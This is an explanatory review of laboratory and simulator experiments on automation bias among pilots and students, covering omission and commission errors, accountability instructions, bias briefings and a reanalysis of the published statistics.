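# Laboratory experiments on training pilots to resist automation bias

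## Automation bias and how it was measured in flight simulators

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began using the term in the 1990s, when they worked with NASA on airline cockpits. It can also occur in nuclear power plants, hospitals and anywhere else a machine monitors or diagnoses something for a person.

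From the 1990s into the 2000s, researchers put pilots and students in flight simulators with automated aids designed to fail. They then tested remedies such as warning people about the errors, ordering them to check the aid, holding them accountable for their performance, and letting them practise with an aid that failed. To judge a remedy, researchers need to know how often people make errors without it, and the clearest figures on this come from one experiment with 80 students.

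### What cockpit aids do

An airliner's flight management computer works out fuel-efficient routes, navigates, monitors the aircraft's systems for faults and can fly the aircraft. Alerting systems display a message when something goes wrong, such as an engine or hydraulic fault. Boeing's version is EICAS, the engine indicating and crew-alerting system; the Airbus version, ECAM, also lists actions for the crew to take. A collision-avoidance system called TCAS sounds an alert when another aircraft becomes a danger and issues a command if a collision looks likely. Electronic checklists keep track of skipped items. All of these devices are called "aids" because they announce events, diagnose faults or recommend actions. The ordinary instruments remain available, so a pilot can usually compare a message about an engine with the engine's own gauges. Checking an aid against instruments or other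 sources before acting is called verification.

Automated aids are right most of the time, and a crew that ignored them would usually fly worse, but they are limited in situations their designers did not foresee. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose No. 2 engine failed after take-off from Singapore in November 2010 and threw debris through the aircraft. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through a huge number of ECAM alerts, often repeating the same actions, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually the pilots set the ECAM list aside, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely.

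The same review also notes that many cockpit displays show only a processed result, so pilots cannot easily see the data behind it or tell whether those data agree with one another. Pilots can verify the result in principle, but the display's design can make this slow.

### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

*Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the bias as the use of an automated aid's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one can lead to two kinds of error.

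In an omission error, a pilot misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. For example, the oil pressure in one engine might fall into the red band on its gauge while a faulty alerting system shows nothing. A crew that relies on the alert may not notice, although the gauge is in plain view.

A commission error is following an automated aid's wrong instruction or advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, the alerting system displays a fire in an engine that is running normally, and the crew shuts the engine down even though the temperature gauge shows no sign of fire. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on five studies, counts both acting without checking the other information and acting in spite of it as commission errors. The two look the same to an observer, and a later group of experiments tried to separate them.

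Complacency is checking an automated system less often than the situation calls for. For example, a first officer might stop comparing the autopilot's altitude with the one air traffic control assigned after the two have matched on hundreds of flights. Complacency doesn't always cause a mistake, so it is harder to measure than errors of omission and commission. Some researchers track pilots' eye movements to see how often they look at a display.

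Researchers also disagree about how much checking a situation "calls for." Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. In the 2017 review, Mosier and colleagues find the idea reasonable but point out that aircraft automation is so reliable that the rule would lead to almost no monitoring, leaving crews unprepared for the rare failure. They treat complacency and automation bias as two results of too much trust in the system. The difference matters for measurement because complacency describes how people watch the system, while omission and commission errors describe what they then miss or do.

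### The checklist study of 1992

The NASA work grew out of a practical question about checklists. Investigators had cited improper use of checklists as a factor in several airline accidents in the late 1980s, and an electronic list that tracks skipped items looked like an obvious improvement. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two designs in the Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, and the other sensed completed items and marked them off automatically. A paper checklist served as the control. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs.

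Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then looked at how crews handled an engine shutdown, apparently in the same simulation. The automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments indicated that the other engine was at fault. The automation was wrong, but 75% of crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down the engine it indicated, compared with 25% of crews with the paper checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports both percentages.

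Those numbers became a standard illustration of automation bias, but the sample was small. If the twelve crews were split evenly among the three checklists, 75% means three crews out of four and 25% means one. Two crews acting differently would have erased the gap. The study is better evidence that trained airline crews can make this error than of how often they make it.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that both memory and the more automatic checklists discouraged crews from gathering information. Anything that makes a procedure automatic, not only an electronic aid, may have this effect.

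### Two test beds

To get more reliable measurements, the researchers needed many more planted failures and participants than a full flight simulator could supply. Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago tested students on a desktop computer, working closely with Mosier, who was at NASA Ames and later at San Francisco State University. The experiments with pilots took place at Ames.

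The students' task ran on NASA software called W/PANES, short for Workload/PerformANcE Simulation, which divides a 14-inch screen into four quadrants:

- At top right is a tracking task. The student uses a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a circle that moves continually. This never stops during a trial and takes the most attention.
- At bottom right is a map, across which a pink square travels from left to right. Each time the square touches a red or blue triangle, called a waypoint, the student presses the button for that colour, as if radioing the aircraft's position.
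- At bottom left are gauges with red zones at both ends. When one indicator enters a red zone the student presses the button for that gauge, and when three do so together the student presses a reset button instead. An indicator that gets no response returns to normal after ten seconds, and the chance is gone.
- At top left is the Automated Monitoring Aid, a message area that announces waypoints and gauge events and recommends the response.

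In this setup, as in flying, a person busy with one demanding task can learn about events elsewhere either by looking or by waiting for a message. That is the feature that matters, although the setup otherwise looks little like flying.

The pilots' version was a part-task simulator, which reproduces some cockpit displays and tasks but not the whole aircraft. Skitka calls it the "mini-ACFS", after the full-size Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator. Airline pilots who already flew "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. This gave the researchers professional subjects and a believable flight, but it limited how many pilots and failures they could study. Airline pilots are much harder to recruit than undergraduates, and a believable flight can include only a few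 failures before the crew starts to expect them.

### How to plant an error

To count these errors, an experimenter has to know the right response to every event. In W/PANES, the experimenters told students that the gauges and the map were 100% accurate, but that the aid might fail to report an event or give faulty information. Students therefore knew that whenever the aid disagreed with a gauge or the map, the gauge or map was right.

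To create an opportunity for an omission error, the experimenter lets a real event happen but suppresses the aid's message about it. For example, an indicator drifts into the red zone while the aid's corner of the screen stays blank. Skitka scored an omission error only if the student did nothing, because a student who pressed the wrong button had evidently seen that something was happening.

To test for commission errors, the aid displays a directive that the instruments contradict, for instance that a gauge is in the red when the gauge shows a normal reading. The student commits the error by following the directive. The pilots' simulator used the same method with more realistic material, including a false engine-fire message that pilots could have checked against five other fire indicators.

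When the planted failure is an event that the aid does not announce, a comparison group without the aid can show how many such events people miss anyway. When the failure is a wrong directive, no true comparison group is possible, because people without an aid receive no directives. Skitka presents the commission figures as a descriptive baseline.

### Eighty students, with and without the aid

In the basic experiment, the researchers assigned 80 undergraduates to use W/PANES, half with the aid and half without it. Each student had two five-minute practice trials with feedback, then flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Those eight trials took a little more than an hour and included 100 events, about one every 40 seconds: 22 waypoints, 22 occasions for the reset button and 56 single-gauge events. The researchers used twelve different trial orders so that the sequence could not explain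 the results.

Students with the aid received a correct message on 88 of the 100 events. The aid displayed nothing on six events and a wrong directive on the other six. Each set of six included two events of each of the three types.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Both groups faced the same events and neither got a message about them, so the difference has to come from having an aid that usually did announce events.

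The wrong directives caused more errors. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six, or 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, while nearly half followed at least five and 23% followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The difference was modest but statistically significant. Skitka's figures for each type of event show where the gain came from.

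| Type of event | Number | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, participants gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how serious the errors are. The overall score doesn't reflect this because it counts every event as one point, even though shutting down a healthy engine is more serious than reporting a position late.

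A student who did only what the aid displayed would have scored 88, and the students who used the aid scored less than one point higher. By checking the gauges and the map, they caught between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they also mishandled about five of the events it announced correctly.

The NASA report's discussion gives students with the aid a "65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 of them, so their accuracy was 59%. The subtotals confirm this, since 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 add up to exactly 88.67. The 65% matches the rate at which students followed wrong directives and was probably copied from there by mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames published the experiment in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in November 1999. Aviation Today's account of that article gives consistent figures: 41%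 of unannounced events missed with the aid, 3% missed without it, and an error rate of 65% on false prompts.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the students who had used the aid underestimated its reliability on average, so too high an opinion of the aid does not explain their reliance on it very well. On average they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Three of the 40 said the aid was 100% reliable, but even those three gave figures above zero when asked how often it had failed. Every student in the group remembered that the gauges were accurate.

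The aid also did not free up attention for other work. Students who had it did no better at the joystick task than those who did not, and both groups rated the session equally difficult and reported equal effort.

Skitka concludes that automation bias comes from working with an aid, not from a general tendency to slack off. The comparison group strongly supports this for omission errors. Commission errors were common, but the experiment doesn't show why. It also doesn't show how well the error rates would carry over to a cockpit. The participants were undergraduates with ten minutes of practice, and their aid failed on 12 of 100 events, far more often than an airline would tolerate. Professional pilots know much more about what a real fault looks like, which should protect them. But they have also spent years with equipment that almost never fails, and Mosier and colleagues note in their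 2017 review that such experience can make complacency worse.

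## Telling pilots and students that they will be held accountable

One possible remedy is to give people a reason to be careful with the aid, without changing how it is explained to them. In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone else. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes accountability, a readiness to explain what one did, from responsibility, an obligation that exists in advance. For example, a pilot may be responsible for monitoring the engines without expecting anyone to ask how often he or she looked at the gauges.

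The idea came from laboratory work on human judgment in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify a judgment were less overconfident and gave less weight to whatever they had learned first. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) review this work for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*. They note that people search for information more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to justify the decision. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, who found the largest benefits when people also did not know their audience. Presumably someone who knows the audience can tailor the answer to it.

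People often make less effort when they share a task, which was another reason to test accountability with automated aids. Aviation Today lists this among the possible explanations for automation bias, with the computer as the teammate. After the basic experiment, Skitka asked the students who had used the aid whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Students who agreed more strongly tended to have made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But a student who leaned on the aid for some other reason might describe it the same way afterwards, so researchers could only find out whether accountability matters by varying how accountable students were.

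### Airline pilots in the part-task simulator

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Burdick told one group of experienced airline pilots that the study would analyse pilots' performance in heavily automated cockpits. They said that experimenters would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automated systems, collect performance data, and interview the pilots afterwards, when they would have to justify their performance and strategies.

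The researchers told the other group only that the study concerned the pilot's role in such cockpits, and that nobody would record their performance because the data-collection computer had broken down. They did not mention an interview. To make the breakdown believable, they turned off the monitors at the observation station while these pilots were in the room. They also kept the video camera off and pointed it away from the pilots. The breakdown was evidently a cover story, because comparing the two groups required performance data from both.

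Pilots could make both omission and commission errors in the simulated flights. The instructions had no significant effect on their performance, although in the laboratory accountability had led participants to check the automation more and make fewer errors.

One possible explanation for this result is that all the pilots felt accountable. Airline pilots must pass regular tests to keep their licences, and they may feel watched in a NASA laboratory even when the experimenters tell them a computer is broken. In that case, the two groups differed only slightly in how accountable they felt. Another possibility is that the pilots took the interview seriously but thought they were already using the automation properly. If so, knowing that an interviewer would ask about it gave them no reason to stop trusting alerts.

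The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. If each group had 15 pilots, for example, and half would normally miss a certain failure, accountability might cut that rate to a third, so that five pilots missed it instead of seven or eight. A difference that small often arises by chance. The null result is therefore good evidence against these instructions having a large effect on pilots, but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

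### The engine fire that was not there

During the flights, the EICAS alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots made a commission error by shutting the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of the five other fire indicators.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down. They knew the right rule but had not applied it when the message appeared. The reminder about the other indicators cannot have helped much either, since so few pilots avoided the error.

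One false alarm cannot show how often pilots follow wrong directives in general. A fire is an emergency, so pilots may act faster on a fire message than on a message about a fuel pump. A later experiment repeated the false alarm with two-person crews, which at least tests whether a second pilot makes a difference.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes how some pilots also justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire, though none had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect to see. A real engine fire normally produces several signs together, so a pilot who believes there is a fire may remember signs that never appeared.

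The pilots may have misread the displays during the flight, or they may have falsely remembered the missing signs later, when asked for reasons. Either possibility is a problem for using accountability to reduce automation bias. A pilot asked to justify a shutdown could sincerely and convincingly cite indications that never appeared. An interviewer could discover the mistake from a recording of the displays, but not from the pilot's account alone. Expecting an interview also may not lead a pilot to check more, because the pilot may already believe that the evidence is all there.

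### Pilots who felt accountable

The instructions made no significant difference, but in the debriefing questionnaire some pilots reported feeling more accountable for their performance and for how they interacted with the automation. Mosier and her co-authors found that these pilots were significantly more likely to check automated functions against other cues, and that they made fewer errors.

Mosier's 2009 article summarizes this finding as fewer errors in general, while the 2012 report by Mosier and colleagues mentions only fewer omission errors. The 2012 version is more plausible. Virtually every pilot made the commission error of acting on the false fire message, so that error could hardly have varied with how accountable pilots felt.

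An early conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), describes accountability as a "debiasing" intervention in two populations, but states its results for subjects who "perceived themselves as accountable". In the pilot experiment, what the researchers told people about accountability made no significant difference, though the paper's wording could easily suggest that telling people they are accountable reduces their errors.

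The correlation with felt accountability does not show that making pilots feel accountable would reduce automation bias. The pilots answered the questionnaire after flying, so their performance could have affected their answers. A pilot who had cross-checked the instruments and caught a failure had good reason to report feeling accountable, while one who had let the automation run might have reported feeling less accountable. A third characteristic could also explain both the checking and the answers. For example, conscientious pilots may check more and also report feeling more accountable, and pilots who know the aircraft's systems well may find checking easier and feel more in charge.

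The researchers also found the pattern after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence. When the main comparison in an experiment shows no difference, researchers can use a questionnaire to make many other comparisons, and some will reach statistical significance by chance. They could settle this with a new experiment in which they predict the link in advance and measure, before the flight, how accountable pilots feel. To show that the feeling is a useful target for training, they would also need a method that reliably increases it in one randomly chosen group and then reduces that group's errors.

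Mosier and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2012 that accountability has to be "internalized rather than imposed" to work in professional pilots. They recommended that airlines build a culture of accountability for decision processes and teach pilots which indicators to check and where to find them. The first recommendation depends on the correlation, but the second is sensible whether or not the correlation is causal, because a pilot who wants to verify a message has to know where to look.

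### More experience, more errors

In the 1998 experiment, professional pilots with more experience were more prone to automation bias. Mosier and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1994 experiment by Victor Riley, in which pilots were more likely than students to keep relying inappropriately on an automated system after it had failed.

Mosier's explanation is that experienced pilots recognise situations by their overall pattern. This works well for what they see outside the window. A veteran can often see that it is time to start descending, while a novice has to calculate. It works less well with electronic displays, where the same number can mean different things in different modes. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in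 which their setting of "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. The cockpit would have looked much the same in either mode, so recognising the pattern was not enough.

That accident involved confusion about a mode rather than a false message, but it illustrates the general point. The phantom memories fit the same explanation, since a pilot needs some idea of what a fire looks like to remember the signs that should go with it.

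The link between experience and errors is also a correlation. Pilots with more years of flying are older on average, may fly different aircraft, and may have trained when airlines taught automation differently. Experience could also explain part of the finding on felt accountability. If newer pilots feel more accountable and also trust the automation less, these traits will occur together even if neither causes the other.

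### Students accountable for different things

The experiment with students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, gave a much more encouraging result. Its 181 participants worked with an automated aid on the same kind of computerised task as in the basic experiment. The researchers made one group accountable for overall performance, one for accuracy, one for response speed and one for the tracking task. A fifth group was not accountable for anything.

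Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for speed or tracking did not. Students who verified the aid's information more often made fewer errors, which supports the explanation that accountability made some students look at the instruments more often.

Mosier and colleagues report no differences in response times despite the more frequent checking, and conclude that verifying the information took no significant extra time. That is probably true when the gauges, the map and the aid share one small screen. In an airliner, the relevant data may be on another display or several menu pages away, so checking could take much longer.

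The students did not choose their own groups, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the pilots' questionnaire and shows that the instructions caused the improvement. It is less clear which part of the instructions did so. Students who were told they would have to account for their accuracy learned both that someone would ask about their results and that accuracy was what counted. The second might have been enough to make them work harder at being accurate, as when a teacher announces that spelling will count toward the grade.

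The groups accountable for speed and tracking did not also make fewer errors, which rules out one version of this objection, that the prospect of an evaluation simply made students try harder at everything. Students may still have put their effort wherever the instructions pointed. Testing that would take another group, whose members are told that accuracy matters most but do not expect to justify anything to anyone. If they did as well as the students accountable for accuracy, clear priorities would explain the benefit.

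The distinction may not matter much to someone designing a training course, since giving trainees a clear priority is easier than interviewing them. Accountability for speed showed no benefit, so an organisation that judges people mainly on how fast they respond should not expect that pressure to make them check the aid. In a later study by Mosier and other colleagues, pilots who had to diagnose a problem quickly searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The effect of time pressure was worse when indicators contradicted each other, which is when checking is most useful.

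The two experiments cannot establish that accountability works on students but not on professionals. The result was significant in one and not in the other, but the effects may still be similar in size. The tasks and the planted failures also differed. The wording of the instructions probably doesn't explain the different results, because the pilots expected to justify their performance and their strategies, which is close to the accountability for overall performance that helped the students. More likely, undergraduates taking part in an experiment have little at stake until someone gives them a reason to care, while pilots bring professional standards with them.

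### Later tests of accountability

Studies outside aviation also give mixed results. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. This made participants less confident but did not change how accurate their judgments were or how they reached them. Participants were accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) rather than for whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability).

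*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared process and outcome accountability directly in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand participants to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did. Process accountability, however, led people to share knowledge more effectively. The accuracy result fits the student experiment, in which accountability for accuracy reduced errors. It also suggests that interviewing pilots about their strategies may be a weaker incentive than recording whether they caught the failures.

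Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the student experiment and one from 2017, and added a third. In both earlier studies the researcher had been present as an authority figure, so Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no such figure in charge. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. These instructions apparently changed how people played, since the two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner, in their own scores and in the partner's scores. The groups did not differ significantly in the combined score, or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the feeling that was supposed to cause the change.

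Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. The forecasting tournament is an exception, where the advantage of accountability for outcomes over accountability for process grew over the ten months. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, while a pilot who accepts a message without checking it gets no sign that the check was missed, because the message is usually correct.

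## Warning students about omission and commission errors

Holding people accountable gives them a reason to check an aid but doesn't teach them what kinds of mistakes to expect. Another approach is to explain automation bias to them. In a March 2000 interview with Aviation Today, Skitka conceded that the problem had no quick solution but suggested that the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training.

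Skitka's group had already tried this on students. The experiment is the second of five in Skitka's NASA report, and its journal version is *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000).

In their earlier experiments, the researchers had told students that they could check the aid's directives, but not that they had to. They thought that requiring the check might be enough to reduce commission errors. They did not know whether students would also need to be told about the two kinds of error, so they tested both types of instruction.

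### Three sets of instructions

Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, which makes 96 crews if a student working alone counts as a crew. In each pair, the researchers picked one student at random to be the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

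Crews used the W/PANES task from the basic experiment. They flew four trials instead of eight, but the aid still failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. If the trials were as busy as before, they included about 50 events, and the aid failed on roughly a quarter of them, about twice the rate in the basic experiment.

As in the basic experiment, every crew heard that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map could not. The experimenters also stressed that the job was to respond correctly. The rest of the instructions differed:

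- With **normal instructions**, students heard that they could check the map or the gauges to verify what the aid told them.
- With the **verify order**, students heard that they must verify every directive in this way.
- With the **bias briefing**, students heard that decision makers tend to rely too much on automated aids, and that this leads to omission and commission errors. The experimenters explained each error and told students how to prevent both: keep monitoring the instruments when the aid is silent, and verify what it recommends. These students also received the order to verify every directive.

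The researchers also tested a change to the display. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, and the other half saw the directive alone.

All three groups knew that the aid made mistakes, so that knowledge cannot explain any difference between them. The briefing added information about the people who use aids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two potential mitigations for automation bias that roughly match these two kinds of information. One is to help users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which the experiment did to some extent for every crew. The other is to address the mental shortcuts behind the bias, which it did only for the briefed crews.

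The briefing was also the only remedy that dealt directly with omission errors. The verify order applied to directives, and the word "Verify" appeared only alongside one. When the aid gave no message, neither gave students a reason to look at the gauges, though a student checking a directive might still have noticed an unannounced event elsewhere on the screen by chance.

### Effects on the two errors

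Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Neither the instructions nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to this number.

Commission errors were more common, averaging 3.25 out of six, and the instructions did affect how often crews made them. The table gives Skitka's averages and standard deviations, which measure how much crews within a group differed, along with percentages calculated from the averages.

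| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share followed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 3.84 | 64% | 1.61 |
| Verify order | 3.31 | 55% | 2.12 |
| Bias briefing, with verify order | 2.59 | 43% | 1.72 |

The 64% rate with normal instructions is almost the same as the 65% in the basic experiment, so the high baseline was not due to chance. On average, briefed crews followed 1.25 fewer wrong directives than crews with normal instructions, a reduction of about a third.

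Briefed crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives, shortly after an experimenter had described this error and told them to verify everything. The correct information was always on the same screen, so a crew that checked every directive and trusted the gauges and the map would have made almost no commission errors. Briefed crews must therefore often have skipped the check, or seen the right reading and followed the aid anyway. The researchers didn't record whether crews looked at the gauges, so the results don't show which.

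The verify order alone produced a smaller drop, of about half an error, which was not statistically significant. Error counts also varied the most among crews in this group. Perhaps some students took the order seriously while others ignored it, but the difference in spread is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on commission errors either. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it did not help students tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped reading it. Two-person crews were as likely as students working alone to make either kind of error.

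### Recalculating the effect

The evidence for the briefing is probably weaker than the published statistics make it look. Skitka used an analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of the differences between groups to the differences among crews within each group. Chance alone would usually produce an F near 1, and larger values are stronger evidence of a real effect. Skitka reports an F of 12.80 for the three sets of instructions.

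The figures in the table are probably correct, because they are consistent with one another. If the researchers divided the 96 crews equally, each group had 32. Totals of 123, 106 and 83 commission errors would then give the three published averages and the reported overall average of 3.25. The three groups' standard deviations also combine to give the reported standard deviation for all crews, 1.88.

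The group averages differ from the overall average by 0.59, 0.06 and 0.66. The calculation is then:

- Variation between groups: 32 × (0.59² + 0.06² + 0.66²) ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6
- Variation within groups: (1.61² + 2.12² + 1.72²) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.35
- F ≈ 12.6 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 3.8

If the instructions made no difference, an F of 3.8 or higher would occur about 3% of the time, and an F of 12.80 or higher about 2 times in 100,000. Skitka states only that the probability is below 5%, which is true of both values.

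The full analysis also included crew size, the prompt and the order of the trials. Such factors can raise F if they explain some of the variation within the groups. But to raise it from 3.8 to 12.80, they would have to explain more than three quarters of that variation, and Skitka reports that none of them affected commission errors. A simpler possibility is that the report gives the variation between groups instead of F. That variation is about 12.6, which is close to 12.80 but not identical.

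A misprint would not explain everything, because the comparisons between pairs of groups also conflict with the standard deviations in the table. After finding an overall difference, Skitka compared the groups two at a time with Tukey tests, which allow for the number of comparisons, and reports that briefed crews made significantly fewer commission errors than both other groups. With the standard deviations in the table, two groups would have to differ by about 1.1 errors to pass this test. The briefing differs from the normal instructions by 1.25 errors but from the verify order by only 0.72, so only the first difference should be significant. The reported Tukey results would make sense if the variation within groups were as small as an F of 12.80 requires, but such small variation conflicts with the standard deviations. Only the original data could settle this, and the abstract of the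 journal article contains no figures.

In the recalculated results, the briefing still led to fewer errors than normal instructions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 2.1 wrong directives out of six, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half. Compared with the order to verify, the interval for the briefing runs from about 0.2 more errors to 1.7 fewer. Explaining the two errors may well have helped more than the order alone, but the experiment does not clearly show that it did.

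Later researchers have repeated the stronger claim. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises the experiment as showing that briefed participants did better than both the control group and those told to verify. The averages are also compatible with the order to verify providing part of the benefit and the explanation of the bias providing the rest, but a reader of that summary could easily conclude that only the explanation works.

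The lack of an effect on omission errors is uncertain too. Skitka does not give separate averages for the three groups, so the briefed crews may have missed somewhat fewer events than the others. If the briefing had reduced omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, the drop would have been about 0.6 errors. Given how much crews varied, an experiment of this size would detect a drop that small only about one time in four. The results show that the briefing did not come close to eliminating omission errors, but it may still have reduced them.

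Another figure for omission errors looks wrong. Skitka reports that 51% of participants made at least one and fewer than 30% made three or more. With an average of 1.85, those percentages would require a standard deviation above 2, but the reported one is 1.81. The numbers are consistent if 51% made at least two omission errors. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, but it changes the estimate of how many crews missed nothing.

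### Conflicting accounts of which error fell

The researchers reported the main finding inconsistently. In a 1998 conference abstract covering both this experiment and a parallel one with pilots, they wrote that the briefing reduced omission errors in students. In the NASA report, Skitka instead wrote that the briefing reduced commission errors and did not change omission errors. The abstract of the journal article matches the NASA report.

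The NASA report is much more likely to be right. It gives each group's average for commission errors, and the later journal abstract rules out an effect on omission errors. The conference abstract may contain a slip, since the two terms are easy to confuse, or reflect an earlier analysis.

An instructor who had read only the conference abstract might expect a briefing to help people notice what an aid has missed, but the fuller accounts do not support that benefit.

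### What the briefing may have changed

Students can follow fewer wrong directives without checking more. If a student responds to the briefing by ignoring a third of the aid's directives at random, without looking at the gauges, that student will follow a third fewer wrong directives but will also ignore a third of the correct ones. A student who checks each directive will reject only the wrong ones. Skitka's results for this experiment do not include responses to the aid's correct messages, so they don't show whether students checked better or just distrusted the aid in general.

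The difference could be large in practice. In the basic experiment, the aid gave 88 correct messages and only six wrong directives. A student who ignored a third of each would avoid about two commission errors but would also ignore 29 correct messages. The student would notice some of the events in those messages anyway, but probably not all.

It is also hard to say which part of the briefing worked. The briefed students heard about the general tendency to over-rely on aids, the two errors, and the ways to prevent them, and they were ordered to verify. No group heard the explanation without the order. The experiment also had no group that heard a talk of similar length on another subject, which would have shown whether the extra attention from the experimenter mattered.

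The briefing may also have revealed what the experiment was about, because students who hear about two errors just before a test are likely to expect those errors in it. They may then watch for wrong directives more closely than they would at work, where months might pass between a training course and the first serious failure.

The timing was favourable in other respects, because students went straight into the trials after the instructions, a demonstration and one five-minute practice session. The researchers did not retest them later, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. They also did not report errors trial by trial, which might have shown whether the benefit was already fading by the end of the session.

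Verification was also unusually easy because students knew which source to believe. In many jobs the other sources can also be wrong, so a person who finds a disagreement still has to decide which one to trust. Briefed students failed to detect 43% of wrong directives even with the right answer on the same screen, so a briefing may help less where checking takes more effort.

But people with more knowledge and more at stake than these students might make better use of the same advice, and the parallel experiment with pilots tested this.

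In the conclusions of the NASA report, Skitka calls the results of the briefing preliminary and encouraging, and lists training as a subject for further research alongside changes to the equipment. One proposed change is to design systems that encourage or even force operators to consult several sources before deciding. Another is to make aids less conspicuous, so that their messages do not draw attention away from other information.

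### A written warning about an AI system's errors

A later experiment by Kupfer and colleagues did measure checking. Its 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, imagined they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed each applicant's suitability rating, supposedly from an AI system.

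The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages. The researchers could therefore measure verification by recording how long participants spent on those pages, how many they visited and how often they clicked.

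The control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read an explanation of how the AI system had produced its ratings. They learned that similar systems sometimes made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that they were responsible for the decision under European data protection law, were obliged to verify the dashboard's ratings, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

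Participants who had read the warning about errors checked more than the control group. Those who had read about their responsibility did not, although they reported feeling more responsible than the others. This result adds to the mixed evidence on accountability and suggests that telling people they must verify does not always make them do it.

Across all participants, those who spent more time on the applicants' individual pages, or opened more of them, tended to choose more suitable applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49). More checking may lead to better decisions, but careful people may both check more and choose better for other reasons.

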